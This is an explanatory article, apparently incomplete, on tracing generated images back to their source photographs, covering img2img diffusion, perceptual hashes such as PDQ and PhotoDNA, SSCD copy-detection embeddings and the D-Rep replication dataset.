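# Tracing generated images back to their source photographs after heavy transformation

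## What it means to trace a generated image to its source

Tracing a generated image means identifying its source photograph, the one someone gave the model to transform. Many image models take a photograph and a written prompt and return a new picture with every pixel recomputed. The new picture may look almost identical to the photograph, resemble an oil painting of it, or keep little beyond its arrangement of light and dark. A photographer may want to identify the source because she suspects an unlicensed copy, and a newsroom may need to know what a doctored picture showed before the edit.

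Ordinary editing software leaves most of the original pixels in place or shifts them in predictable ways, so a program that compares pixels or small patches can often match a copy to its original. An image model keeps none of the original pixels, so tracing its output to a source photograph has to rely on features the two pictures still share, such as composition, a face or the way a shadow falls. However, unrelated pictures can share these features too.

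### Four questions about origin

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture of a red fishing boat in a harbour. Someone runs it through an image model with the prompt "oil painting, storm" and posts the result. People ask at least four different questions about where that painting came from, and they often treat an answer to one as an answer to another.

Someone with a generated painting of a boat may ask which photograph went into the model. They have only the painting and a large collection of photographs, so they have to search the collection for the source. The painting is the query and the collection is the reference set.

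One task is verification, which means determining whether the model made a particular painting from a particular photograph. The photographer needs this because she already suspects one image and wants a yes or no about a single pair.

Someone tracing a painting generated from a photograph of a boat may ask which training images influenced it. Estimating this is called training-data attribution. The model learned what storms and brushstrokes look like from an enormous number of pictures before anyone uploaded the boat photograph. That photograph may never have been in the training set, and a seascape that was in it may have influenced the painting's sky even though nobody uploaded it.

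Or they may ask which model made the painting. *CHORD* (Fu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a version of this question: how anyone can verify, from a single image, that it came from one particular protected generator. It uses an invisible watermark, a faint statistical signal that the generator adds while making the image and that a detector can read. The boat painting and every other output of the same generator would carry this signal, so finding it doesn't help narrow down the source photograph.

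Finding a source photograph and verifying it are both harder because a generated image can resemble a photograph it wasn't made from. Two tourists on the same quay can take nearly the same picture of the same boat a minute apart, and if a model turns one of those pictures into a painting, the painting will resemble both. Comparing the images afterwards can give very good evidence of which file went into the model, or almost none.

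### What image-to-image generation does to a photograph

The basic method, image-to-image generation or img2img, comes from *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021). It relies on diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time. Meng and colleagues noticed that the process can also start partway, from a real picture with some noise added.

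In the common open models, an encoder network first compresses the photograph into a smaller array of numbers called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 2, for example, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values and its latent has 4,096. This compression loses some fine texture before any noise is added.

Next the program adds noise to the latent:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

In this formula, x_0 is the latent of the source photograph, t is how far the program runs the noising process, and x_t is the resulting noisy latent. ε is an array of the same shape as x_0, filled with independent draws from the standard normal distribution. ᾱ_t is a number that the model's designers fix in advance for each t. It falls from nearly 1, where there is almost no noise, to nearly 0, where x_t is almost all noise. If ᾱ_t is 0.25, x_0 has a weight of 0.5 and ε has a weight of about 0.87. Meng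 and colleagues write the same step as x(t) = α(t)x(0) + σ(t)z, and the formula above is their "variance preserving" case, in which α² + σ² = 1.

Noise destroys fine detail before broad layout. A patch of sky covers hundreds of entries in the latent, and averaging over them cancels most of the noise, so the sky's colour and outline remain readable. An eyelash or a rivet on the hull may cover only one entry, so averaging cannot remove its noise.

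A second network then removes the noise in steps. At each step it estimates the noise in x_t, the program subtracts a portion of the estimate, and t goes down. The prompt enters here. The usual method, classifier-free guidance, makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

ε_θ is the network's estimate, θ stands for its learned weights, c is the prompt, ∅ is an empty prompt, s is the guidance scale and ε̃ is the estimate that the program actually uses. Where the noise has wiped out the rivets, the network fills in whatever rivets are plausible given the prompt and the surviving layout. When t reaches zero, a decoder turns the latent back into pixels.

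The setting that matters most for tracing is strength, which controls how much noise is added to the source image. In Hugging Face's *Image-to-image*, the manual page for a popular open-source implementation, strength runs from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.8. With 50 scheduled denoising steps, about 25 run at strength 0.5 and all 50 run at strength 1, where the setting "essentially ignores image". If someone uploaded the boat photograph at strength 1, it would have been an input, but the output would contain practically no evidence of it.

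Meng and colleagues measured the trade-off on rough stroke paintings that their method turned into photographs. As they added more noise, the outputs became more realistic by a standard statistical comparison with real images, and moved further from the input in squared pixel distance. For reasonable inputs they found that starting points between 0.3 and 0.6 of the way along worked well. They also proved a ceiling on how far the output can stray. With probability at least 1 − δ,

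‖g − y‖² ≤ σ²(Cσ² + d + 2√(−d · log δ) − 2 log δ)

where g is the input picture, y the output, σ the standard deviation of the added noise, d the count of numbers in the picture, and C a limit on the squared size of the denoising network's output. They state it for a variant that keeps the picture at full weight and piles noise on top. With little noise, the output has to stay close to its source. With a lot, the ceiling rises so high that it rules out almost nothing.

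### Editors that follow instructions

Much current editing uses instruction-based editors, which take a photograph and a sentence such as "make the boat blue". InstructPix2Pix, the model whose approach later editors followed, learned from synthetic examples that paired an instruction with images, and it needs no tuning for each new picture.

According to Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation, FLUX.2, a recent model family from the German company Black Forest Labs, starts from random noise and takes the photograph as a separate set of reference tokens, small chunks of encoded image that the network can use while it builds the new one. No noise is added to the photograph itself, so the model can copy a texture closely even while moving the object that carries it, which plain img2img cannot do at high strength. It can also take only a mood from the photograph. Black Forest Labs says in its current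 developer guide that there is no mask or strength setting, that the prompt determines what happens to the image, and that users should check the result when unchanged pixels matter. One request can combine up to ten images, so a single output may have ten sources.

An image editor told to change one part of a photograph may also change other parts. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (2026) uses maps of pixel differences to show that Qwen-Image-Edit, an editor from Alibaba, altered a fox and a woman's appearance in edits whose instructions had nothing to do with either. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Chan and Allen (2026) gave seven editors 100 marketing and design tasks, many of them ending "Keep everything else the same", and ran each task ten times. Panels of five people passed between 34% and 83% of single attempts, depending on the model. These rates don't measure damage to the source, because a failed attempt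 may have followed the instruction badly but left the rest of the picture alone. However, the ten attempts at one task often differed visibly from one another, some with drift in the structure of the object. The same photograph and instruction can therefore produce many different outputs, some much easier to trace than others.

Retinal scans give an unusually clean test of whether identity survives editing, because a person's two eyes differ and each eye stays recognisable from scan to scan. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (2026), readers judged whether pairs of images showed the same eye. After plain noising and denoising (img2img), with settings chosen for the success of the edit, they answered "different" more often than "same". On edits from InstructPix2Pix and Prompt-to-Prompt, another text-guided method, they did about as well as on pairs of real scans. However, automatic classifiers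 detected a loss of identity in all three methods as editing strength rose, in some cases a drastic loss after a minor edit. Retinal scans are very different from street scenes, but the ordering fits how the methods work. At high strength, img2img tends to keep layout and invent texture, while an editor with access to the intact photograph has a better chance of keeping a particular face or eye.

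The guidance scale used in an edit also affects how much of the source photograph survives. Atrash and Tirer (2026), in *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing*, ran two editing methods on 700 test images. DDPM inversion maps the source image back into noise and regenerates from there, while FlowEdit moves directly from source to edit. Atrash and Tirer measured distance from the source with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look, on which 0 means identical. Picking the best guidance scale for each image instead of the fixed default reduced the average distance from 0.258 to 0.147 for FlowEdit and from 0.246 to 0.158 for DDPM inversion, and the outputs matched their prompts as well as before. The default settings discarded more of the source than the edits required, so two people can make the same change to the same photograph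 and leave quite different amounts of evidence of the original.

### How heavy is heavy

To compare a transformed picture with its original, researchers usually turn both into embeddings, lists of numbers from a neural network trained so that related images land close together. Cosine similarity measures the angle between the two lists, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they have nothing in common. Fu and colleagues changed each of 200 generated images in various ways and measured how far its embeddings had moved, using two networks. Meta's DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and they use it to gauge whether two pictures show the same particular thing. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match images with captions, and they use it to gauge whether two pictures would get the same description. The last column below gives PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel comparison in decibels, where higher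 numbers mean closer matches.

| Change | DINOv2 | CLIP | LPIPS | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation shift | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.018 | 37.6 |
| Rotation by 5° | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.187 | 16.3 |
| Heavy WebP compression | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.090 | 31.5 |
| Img2img, strength 0.15 | 0.848 | 0.939 | 0.093 | 26.2 |
| Img2img, strength 0.30 | 0.761 | 0.916 | 0.155 | 23.6 |
| Img2img, strength 0.50 | 0.578 | 0.870 | 0.271 | 20.8 |
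| Two unrelated images | 0.030 | 0.669 | 0.835 | 7.4 |

None of the ordinary edits tested, including cropping, blurring and colour changes, took DINOv2 similarity below 0.870. Img2img regeneration fell below that even at the lowest strength tested, and at strength 0.50 it reached 0.578. A drop below the range of ordinary edits is a reasonable working definition of "heavy" transformation. The other metrics would mislead anyone who relied on them alone. By PSNR, a five-degree rotation is a bigger change than regenerating the whole image at strength 0.50. By CLIP similarity, the same regeneration is a smaller change than WebP compression, because a boat that has become a slightly different boat still fits the same caption.

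A score of 0.578 is far enough from 0.030 to distinguish a source photograph from a random unrelated picture, but a search must also distinguish it from the most similar wrong picture in the collection. Among a million photographs, the closest wrong match for a harbour will be another harbour, quite possibly with a red boat in it, and its score will be far above the average for random pairs. Fu and colleagues had no reason to measure this, since they used the scores only to sort mild edits from severe ones. Their test images also came from a generator, not a camera, and their table gives averages with no spread. They tested strengths only up to 0.50, well below the default of 0.8 in Hugging Face's library.

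### Scoring a search, and scoring a verdict

A search tool ranks the whole reference set by similarity to the query. Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the true source comes first. Mean average precision (mAP) also gives partial credit when the true source ranks lower. When each query has exactly one true source, its score is 1 divided by the rank of that source, and mAP is the average score over all queries. Suppose five queries place their true sources at ranks 1, 1, 2, 4 and 100. Top-1 accuracy is 2 / 5, or 40%, and mAP is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 5, or about 55%. mAP is useful when a person will look through the first few candidates, but of little use when an automatic system acts on the first one.

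Verification produces a yes or a no, usually by checking whether a similarity score passes a threshold. It can miss a real source or make a false link, naming a photograph that is not the source. Raising the threshold reduces false links but increases misses, so one error rate means very little without the other.

Most published search tests are closed, meaning the true source is always in the reference set. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it leaves out the most common situation in practice, where the source is a private photograph that nobody has indexed, or no source exists because the model worked from text alone. An open test includes such queries, and the correct response to them is "none of these". A tool that always names its top candidate can do well on a closed test and badly on an open one. For example, if only 100 of 1,000 queries have their source in the collection,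 and the tool identifies 80% of those correctly, it finds 80 sources and makes 920 false links.

The obvious repair is a threshold, so that the tool names a photograph only when the match is strong. Then the size of the collection begins to bite. Imagine a comparison that wrongly declares a match for only 0.01% of unrelated pairs, one in 10,000. Run one query against a million photographs and the expected number of false links is

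1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100.

If the true source is also in the collection, and the tool recognises it nine times out of ten, a link that the tool reports has less than a 1% chance of being right. The expected number of false links does not depend on the errors being independent, though in practice they will cluster, with generic sunsets collecting hundreds and unusual subjects collecting none. With a million references, limiting false links to one per hundred queries requires an error rate of one in a hundred million pairs. Researchers can measure rates that small, because 1,000 queries against a million references make a billion pairs, but top-1 accuracy and mAP on a closed test do not measure them.

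The same 0.01% false match rate is excellent for the photographer with a single suspect. She makes one comparison, so if the painting is unrelated to her boat photograph, the chance of a false match is one in 10,000. This holds only if she had a reason to suspect the painting before she compared the two images. If she found it by using a search engine to get the closest match among a million images, the search has already selected the image most likely to produce a false match, and the one in 10,000 figure no longer applies.

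## Perceptual hashes: PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

The way to search a large collection that takes the least computation is to reduce every picture to a short string of bits and compare the strings. A perceptual hash is such a string, computed so that pictures that look alike get similar strings. File hashes such as MD5, which forensic examiners use to recognise exact copies, cannot do this because saving a photograph in another format changes its hash completely, as Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) point out in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, a test of Facebook's hashing software on police evidence.

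Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, Facebook (now Meta) released PDQ in 2019, and Apple proposed NeuralHash in 2021. Microsoft and Apple wanted to recognise known images of child sexual abuse when someone shared them again, and Facebook uses PDQ against harmful content more generally. A platform keeps a list of hashes of known images and compares the hash of each upload with it. People who repost a picture tend to shrink it, recompress it or add a logo, so a hash most needs to tolerate those changes.

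### How PDQ turns a picture into 256 bits

PDQ is the easiest of the three to explain because its code is public. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), Facebook credited much of the idea to pHash, an older hash that works in nearly the same way. The steps below follow the documentation for a Go implementation, pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026).

The program shrinks the photograph to at most 512 by 512 pixels, converts it to grey, then blurs it and reduces it to a grid of 64 by 64. Next it applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of light-and-dark waves of different widths. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the strength of each wave is

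C(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

where p(x, y) is the grey value in column x and row y, both numbered from 0 to 63, u is the number of half-waves across the picture and v is the number down it. C(1, 1), for example, is large when the top-left and bottom-right corners are brighter than the other two.

PDQ keeps the 256 strengths with u and v both from 1 to 16 and finds their median. Strengths above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, so a normal photograph gets a hash with 128 ones and 128 zeros.

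Even the narrowest of these waves has bands a sixteenth of the picture wide, so the rivets on the red boat's hull have almost no effect on the hash. Converting the picture to grey removes most of the colour information. Changes in brightness or contrast also have little effect. If someone multiplies every grey value by a positive number a and adds b, the addition leaves each strength unchanged because the light and dark parts of a wave cancel. The multiplication scales every strength and the median by a, so every comparison comes out the same unless some pixels have reached pure black or white.

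PDQ also scores each picture from 0 to 100 for how much visible structure it contains, and Meta recommends discarding hashes that score 49 or less. A photograph of a harbour in thick fog might have no usable hash.

### Hamming distance and the cut-off

To compare two hashes, a program counts the positions where they differ, called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2.

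Meta's documentation, as quoted on pkg.go.dev, recommends counting two PDQ hashes as a match if their distance is 31 or less. Dalins and colleagues used 30. This makes almost no difference, because two hashes with 128 ones each always differ in an even number of bits, so their distance can't be 31.

If two photographs have nothing to do with each other, each of the 256 comparisons is roughly a coin toss. The average distance is then 128, with a standard deviation of √256 / 2 = 8, and the cut-off lies 12 standard deviations below the average. The chance that an unrelated pair lands at or below a cut-off t is

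P = 2⁻²⁵⁶ · Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ (256 choose i)

For t = 31, this probability is about 8 × 10⁻³⁸, so a search through a million photographs would produce about 10⁻³¹ chance matches per query.

Real photographs mostly bear this out. *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared about 50 million pairs from a million Flickr photographs and found an average distance of exactly half the bits, with a standard deviation of 8.2 bits. However, the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, whereas if the bits were coin tosses, the closest of 50 million pairs should differ in more than 80. That pair was probably two near-copies of one picture, since the study had removed only exact duplicate files.

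In practice, false matches come from pictures that have something in common, which the coin-toss figure doesn't account for. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large dataset for training image generators, used the 64-bit pHash to remove about 21.6 million duplicates. Some of the groups it found contained unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit because they shared a coarse layout of light and dark. PDQ has four times as many bits and is less prone to this error, but it records the same kind of information. Dalins and colleagues found that some PDQ bits were biased towards 1 or 0 within a single collection, and suggested that pictures of one genre share standard compositions, as passport photographs do. Harbour scenes might well share one too, with their horizons and bright skies.

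### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

Microsoft has not published PhotoDNA in full. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from what is known. The program reduces the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and covers it with 36 overlapping squares. In each square it adds up the rises and falls in brightness separately, both horizontally and vertically, which gives four numbers. The resulting 144 numbers, each from 0 to 255, form a 1,152-bit hash.

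Hamming distance suits these numbers badly. In binary, 127 is 01111111 and 128 is 10000000, so two neighbouring values differ in all eight bits. Users usually take the Euclidean distance instead:

d = √Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

The distance between two PhotoDNA hashes runs from 0 to 3,060, and Steinebach knows of no official cut-off for a match. He tried several on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, a deliberately difficult set. At 150 the hash matched over 98% of recompressed or resized copies, and no two different photographs matched until the cut-off reached 225. He recommends a cut-off between 150 and 175, but warns that a service checking billions of pictures may need a lower one. Recognising even moderately cropped copies required a cut-off so high that false matches became unavoidable.

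He also compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a collection of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a colour and a black-and-white version of the same photograph. The next pair, at 221, was two shots from one series, and later pairs included shots of a single scene in which giraffes had moved their heads. These pairs of different photographs show the problem of the two tourists on the quay in real data. PhotoDNA separates such pictures with a cut-off of 150, but raising the cut-off to catch heavily altered copies will start to link one tourist's photograph to the other's.

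NeuralHash replaces the hand-designed steps with a neural network, which turns the picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. The program then computes 96 bits from it:

hᵢ = 1 if wᵢ · z > 0, otherwise 0

Here z is the embedding and wᵢ is one of 96 fixed lists of 128 weights. Each bit records which side of a dividing line the embedding falls on. The hash tolerates edits because training can teach the network to treat a crop of a picture much like the whole.

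McKeown and Buchanan made ordinary edits to 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared the PDQ and NeuralHash hashes of each edited photograph with those of its original. The table gives the average share of bits that differed. Meta's cut-off for PDQ is 31 of 256 bits, or 12.1%.

| Change | PDQ | NeuralHash |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression at quality 30 | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlarging by half | 2.4% | 0.4% |
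| Reducing to a 96-pixel thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Adding a small logo in one corner | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Cropping 5% from each side | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Two unrelated photographs | 50.0% | 49.7% |

NeuralHash copes better with the crop than PDQ, but by less than it first appears, because a 96-bit hash varies more by chance than a 256-bit one. The average distance between an original and its cropped copy is 5.4 standard deviations below the average for unrelated pairs with PDQ, and 7.3 below it with NeuralHash. PDQ does better with compression, where the gap is about 15 standard deviations, compared with 8 for NeuralHash.

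Dalins and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. Changing the file format left 99.96% of images within the cut-off. Adding an opaque logo a quarter the size of the image's shorter side pushed just over half of them outside it.

PDQ handles cropping poorly because its waves run from edge to edge, and trimming the edges moves everything that remains to a different point in each wave. Mirroring also changes the hash, but in a predictable way. Replacing column x with column 63 − x multiplies C(u, v) by (−1)ᵘ, so half of the strengths change sign and about half of the bits flip. PDQ's software therefore computes hashes for all eight rotated and mirrored versions of a picture, and a search can try each of them. McKeown (2025), in *Beyond Hamming Distance*, found that a distance measure that accounts for where in the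 hash the changes fall can recognise a mirrored picture without any new hash. Crops have no such short list of versions to try. When Dalins and colleagues used all eight hashes on cropped images, the nearest one was still about 57 bits away on average.

In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) built a newer neural hash, DinoHash, from DINOv2, the network that Fu and colleagues used to measure how much img2img changes a picture. They cropped a fifth from each side of a million generated images, compressed the results heavily, and then blurred them or altered their brightness or contrast. DinoHash kept 12% more of its bits on average than the best earlier hashes and watermarks. Its false match rate was too small to measure, so they calculated it from the coin-toss formula. That formula assumes the pictures are unrelated, so it doesn't estimate how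 often DinoHash would falsely match lookalikes.

### Deliberate attacks

People usually crop photographs without thinking about hashes, but some alter pictures on purpose, either to escape a match or to make an innocent picture match a listed one. Several early studies concluded that the hashes were weak against both kinds of attack. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They argued that those studies had allowed the attacker too much visible damage to the picture and too many attempts, and they repeated the tests on 100 images with tighter limits.

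No attempt to forge a match with a chosen hash succeeded, which makes it harder to deliberately make an unrelated photograph look like an image's source. Attempts to escape a match had more mixed results than the general conclusion of robustness suggests. PDQ resisted them in nearly every trial and NeuralHash in most, but PhotoDNA failed in most trials against the strongest attack. Randomly flipping a tenth of the hash bits cut those failures sharply.

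*Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes how a publisher can make small changes to a picture before release so that its hash is harder to disturb afterwards. Versions of PhotoDNA and PDQ needed relatively small changes, but several neural hashes needed larger ones. A publisher can choose a weaker setting to preserve the picture's appearance, with less protection as a result. The method helps only with unreleased photographs.

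### What regeneration does to a hash

Img2img destroys fine detail first and broad layout last. PDQ ignores fine detail and records broad layout, so light regeneration should in principle disturb it rather little. The transform makes this more precise. Because C(u, v) is a plain sum over the grid, the change in it after regeneration is

ΔC(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ Δp(x, y) · cos(π(2x + 1)u / 128) · cos(π(2y + 1)v / 128)

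where Δp is the new grey value minus the old one. If the model has only invented new brushstrokes, Δp flickers between positive and negative over short distances and the terms nearly cancel. If it has turned a bright sky into a storm, Δp is negative over half the picture and the terms add up.

Changing only the sky changes all 256 strengths and their median, because every wave crosses the whole picture. A bit flips when its strength crosses the median, which happens first to strengths that were close to it. If the model moves the boat, Δp has one patch at the boat's old position and another at its new one, and both change the strengths. An editor that returns the scene in a wider or tighter framing has in effect cropped it as well.

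PDQ may recognise some regenerated pictures more easily than slightly tilted copies of the original. In Fu and colleagues' DINOv2 scores, img2img at strength 0.50 was a far bigger change than a five-degree rotation. But PDQ is closer to a blurred pixel comparison, which scored the rotation as the bigger change, and Dalins and colleagues found that PDQ's matches dropped sharply for rotations beyond about five degrees.

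The closest direct test is *Robust Hashing Meets Inpainting* (Steinebach and Yannikos, 2025), which evaluated PhotoDNA, Blockhash, rHash and ISCC against generative inpainting. Inpainting replaces a selected region with generated content, while style transfer transforms the whole image (*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, 2026). The hashes were poor at detecting the inpainting, although trivial changes such as cropping still disrupted them.

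A perceptual hash can still match a photograph after part of the image has been replaced. Steinebach and Yannikos treat this as a defect, and for a moderator it is one, since a picture with a new and possibly harmful meaning can pass as the harmless original. But it is useful for tracing. If someone replaces a fishing boat in a harbour photograph with a warship and leaves the rest unchanged, a hash that overlooks the warship will still match the original. Steinebach and Yannikos also warn that inpainting can produce enough false matches to overload a detection system.

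That result does not carry over to pictures in which the model has redrawn everything. Dalins and colleagues, McKeown and Buchanan, and Steinebach in his PhotoDNA study all measured ordinary edits, so their averages do not give a match rate for img2img or instruction-based editors. Such a rate would also have to be reported for a specific model, prompt and strength, and even then the hash distance would vary from one run to the next.

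The photographer with one suspect painting can still learn something from a hash, because she can use a looser cut-off than a search needs. If PDQ bits behave like coin tosses, two unrelated images come within 100 bits of each other about once in 3,600 comparisons, so a distance of 95 between the painting and her photograph would be fair evidence that they share a layout. But the other tourist's photograph has much the same layout, as do many pictures with a boat in the middle and a horizon behind it. She would do better to hash other photographs taken from the same quay and compare their distances from the painting. If several are as close as hers, she cannot tell from the hash which one went into the model.

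## Copy-detection embeddings and the D-Rep test of replication

PDQ and PhotoDNA hashes keep features of a picture that their designers chose in advance, whereas a copy-detection network learns from examples which features to keep. During training, a program edits pictures and adjusts the network's weights until the original and edited versions of a picture get similar embeddings and unrelated pictures get different ones. Whether such a network can match the red boat to its painted version depends on how closely the edits in its training resemble the changes an image model makes.

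### How SSCD learns to recognise a copy

Researchers who study copying by image models have relied heavily on SSCD, a network from Meta. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) counts two pictures as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional image. By that definition, a cropped and recoloured version of the boat photograph is a copy, but the other tourist's photograph of the same boat is not.

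At each training step the program takes 4,096 pictures and makes two altered versions of each. It crops, flips, blurs or recolours them at random, and sometimes rotates them, compresses them or adds text and emoji. The network turns each of the 8,192 versions into an embedding, in the standard model a list of 512 numbers scaled to length 1. If versions i and j come from the same picture, the basic form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

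ℓ(i, j) = −log( exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ · zₖ / τ) )

where zᵢ is the embedding of version i, zᵢ · zⱼ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, and the sum runs over every version in the batch except i itself. The loss is small when i is much closer to its twin than to the 8,190 versions of other pictures. The constant τ, set to 0.05, magnifies differences: raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its exponential by e², or about 7.4.

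Pizzi and colleagues add a second term:

−(1/N) Σᵢ log( minⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ )

N is the number of embeddings, and j runs only over versions of other pictures. The logarithm drops steeply as a distance nears zero, so the penalty falls mainly on different pictures with almost identical embeddings, and training pushes them apart. Given 30 times the weight of the first term, the penalty raised the network's score on the DISC21 test from 33.0 to 50.4 out of 100. In a preliminary experiment, the same term made a network worse at sorting pictures into categories. Classification requires similar embeddings for all boat photographs, which copy detection must keep separate.

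### DISC21 and edits made by hand

Facebook built DISC21 for a contest in 2021. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) divides image similarity into nested levels: identical files, edited copies, pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same kind of object. DISC21 tests the detection of edited copies. It has a reference set of a million pictures and two sets of 50,000 queries. The test is open because only 10,000 queries in each set have their source in the reference set.

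Software made about 60% of the alterations and people made the rest, according to Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022) in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*. The people worked in GIMP, a free photo editor, and spent about three minutes on each picture, using two to five tools. They could warp, filter or draw on the picture, or paste it into another one, as long as they could still recognise the source. The contest entries performed worst on severe crops and on sources pasted onto unrelated pictures, when either was combined with small pixel-level changes.

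The contest used micro average precision, which differs from the mAP described earlier. It puts the proposed matches for all queries into one list, sorted by confidence:

µAP = Σᵢ p(i) · Δr(i)

p(i) is the share of the first i proposals that are correct, and Δr(i) is the share of all true copies that the i-th proposal adds. A proposal for a query with no source is always an error. A tool can therefore do well only if one threshold suits every query, which is what an automatic system needs.

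The general-purpose method that SSCD extends scored 13.1 on this measure, and SSCD trained on DISC21's own training pictures scored 61.5. Subtracting a multiple of the query's average similarity to its nearest neighbours in a separate background collection raised that to 72.5. This corrects for common subjects, because a harbour photograph resembles thousands of other harbour photographs, and a similarity of 0.6 is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it would be for a picture of something rare. DrivenData's contest page, *Facebook AI Image Similarity Challenge*, lists winning scores of 83.3 for entries that could compare pictures in any way and 63.5 for entries limited to one short embedding per picture.

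Those scores apply to a collection of a million reference pictures. Douze and colleagues give the example of a tool that finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and makes 1,500 false links, so 80% of its links are right. If the collection grows tenfold without adding true sources, the tool still finds 6,000 copies but makes about 15,000 false links, so 29% of its links are right.

### Copies and subjects: SSCD against CLIP

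CLIP gives two photographs of fishing boats similar embeddings because it learned from captions, while SSCD is trained to separate them. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) compared ten networks, including these two, on ten collections with different definitions of a correct match. The table gives mAP in percent for five of the collections.

| Correct match | SSCD | CLIP |
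|---|---|---|
| Another photograph of the same Paris landmark | 45.8 | 68.9 |
| Another picture of the same subject, out of 1,200 subjects | 31.4 | 62.1 |
| A picture containing an altered cut-out from the original | 67.0 | 20.4 |
| Half of the original, with a diffusion model filling in the rest | 99.9 | 47.5 |
| A small square of the original, with a diffusion model filling in the rest | 96.1 | 8.8 |

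CLIP is better when a different photograph of the same thing counts as a correct match, whereas SSCD is better when one picture contains part of another. CLIP's strength is a drawback for tracing, where a different photograph of the same landmark is a false link.

SSCD's near-perfect scores in the last two rows are weak evidence of how well it handles heavy transformation. A diffusion model generated much of each picture but kept a piece of the original, which img2img does not do.

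### SSCD on the outputs of Stable Diffusion

The first large searches with SSCD looked for memorised training images. Researchers generated images from text prompts, with no input photograph, and checked whether they reproduced anything in the generator's training set.

In the 2022 study, Somepalli and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 9,000 captions from a collection of 12 million training images, then used SSCD to find each output's closest match in the collection. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and many of these visibly reproduced an object or a background. No output matched the image whose caption had prompted it. Some phrases did repeatedly produce particular images; for example, prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time.

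The search covered 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the model's training data, so it must have missed copies. One output closely resembled Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not among the images searched.

A year later, in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 prompts written by real users through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the outputs with about 400 million training images. About 1,200 outputs, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5. The drop from 1.88% doesn't show that copying had fallen, because the model, the prompts and the reference set had all changed. The second search also compared each output with 33 times as many images, which made a high score more likely.

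Somepalli and colleagues think the 1.2% is probably too low, because SSCD misses some copies, but they also show false matches among the high scores. Most of these involved plain textures, a shared style or animated images. The researchers suggest that SSCD does poorly on such pictures because it was trained mostly on real photographs. It may therefore also have trouble matching the boat photograph to its painted version.

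The cut-off of 0.5 is also low. According to the documentation for the released model, *sscd copy detection*, a similarity above 0.75 identifies a copy with 90% precision on DISC21. Somepalli and colleagues justify 0.5 by the strong visual likeness they saw above it, and that cut-off is reasonable for finding candidates for a person to inspect.

Researchers still used SSCD this way in 2025. *FPAN* (2025), which presents a method for reducing copying, takes each output's top SSCD score and reports the 95th percentile, so that the many original outputs do not hide the few that are close to a training image.

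### D-Rep: 40,000 pairs and a scale from 0 to 5

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argued in *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models* that SSCD and similar networks were unsuitable for generated images because they had learned to recognize images after crops and flips, but not after the changes a diffusion model makes. They built the D-Rep dataset to train and test a replacement.

D-Rep contains 40,000 pairs of pictures, drawn from the closest matches between 1.8 million prompts from real users and the titles of 12 million pictures from the web. Each pair consists of a picture that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the prompt and the real picture with the matching title. Ten trained people split the pairs evenly and rated how far each generated picture replicated the real one, from 0 for no replication to 5 for total replication. Each person set aside about 600 doubtful pairs out of 4,000 for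 a group vote, so a single person decided about 85% of the ratings.

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 15.9% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 25.5% | 17.6% | 6.9% |

The 40,000 generated images in D-Rep were made without a real picture as input, so D-Rep measures how well a program predicts people's judgments of similarity. But OriPID, a later dataset, uses photographs that were run through img2img.

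### How PDF-Embedding uses the ratings

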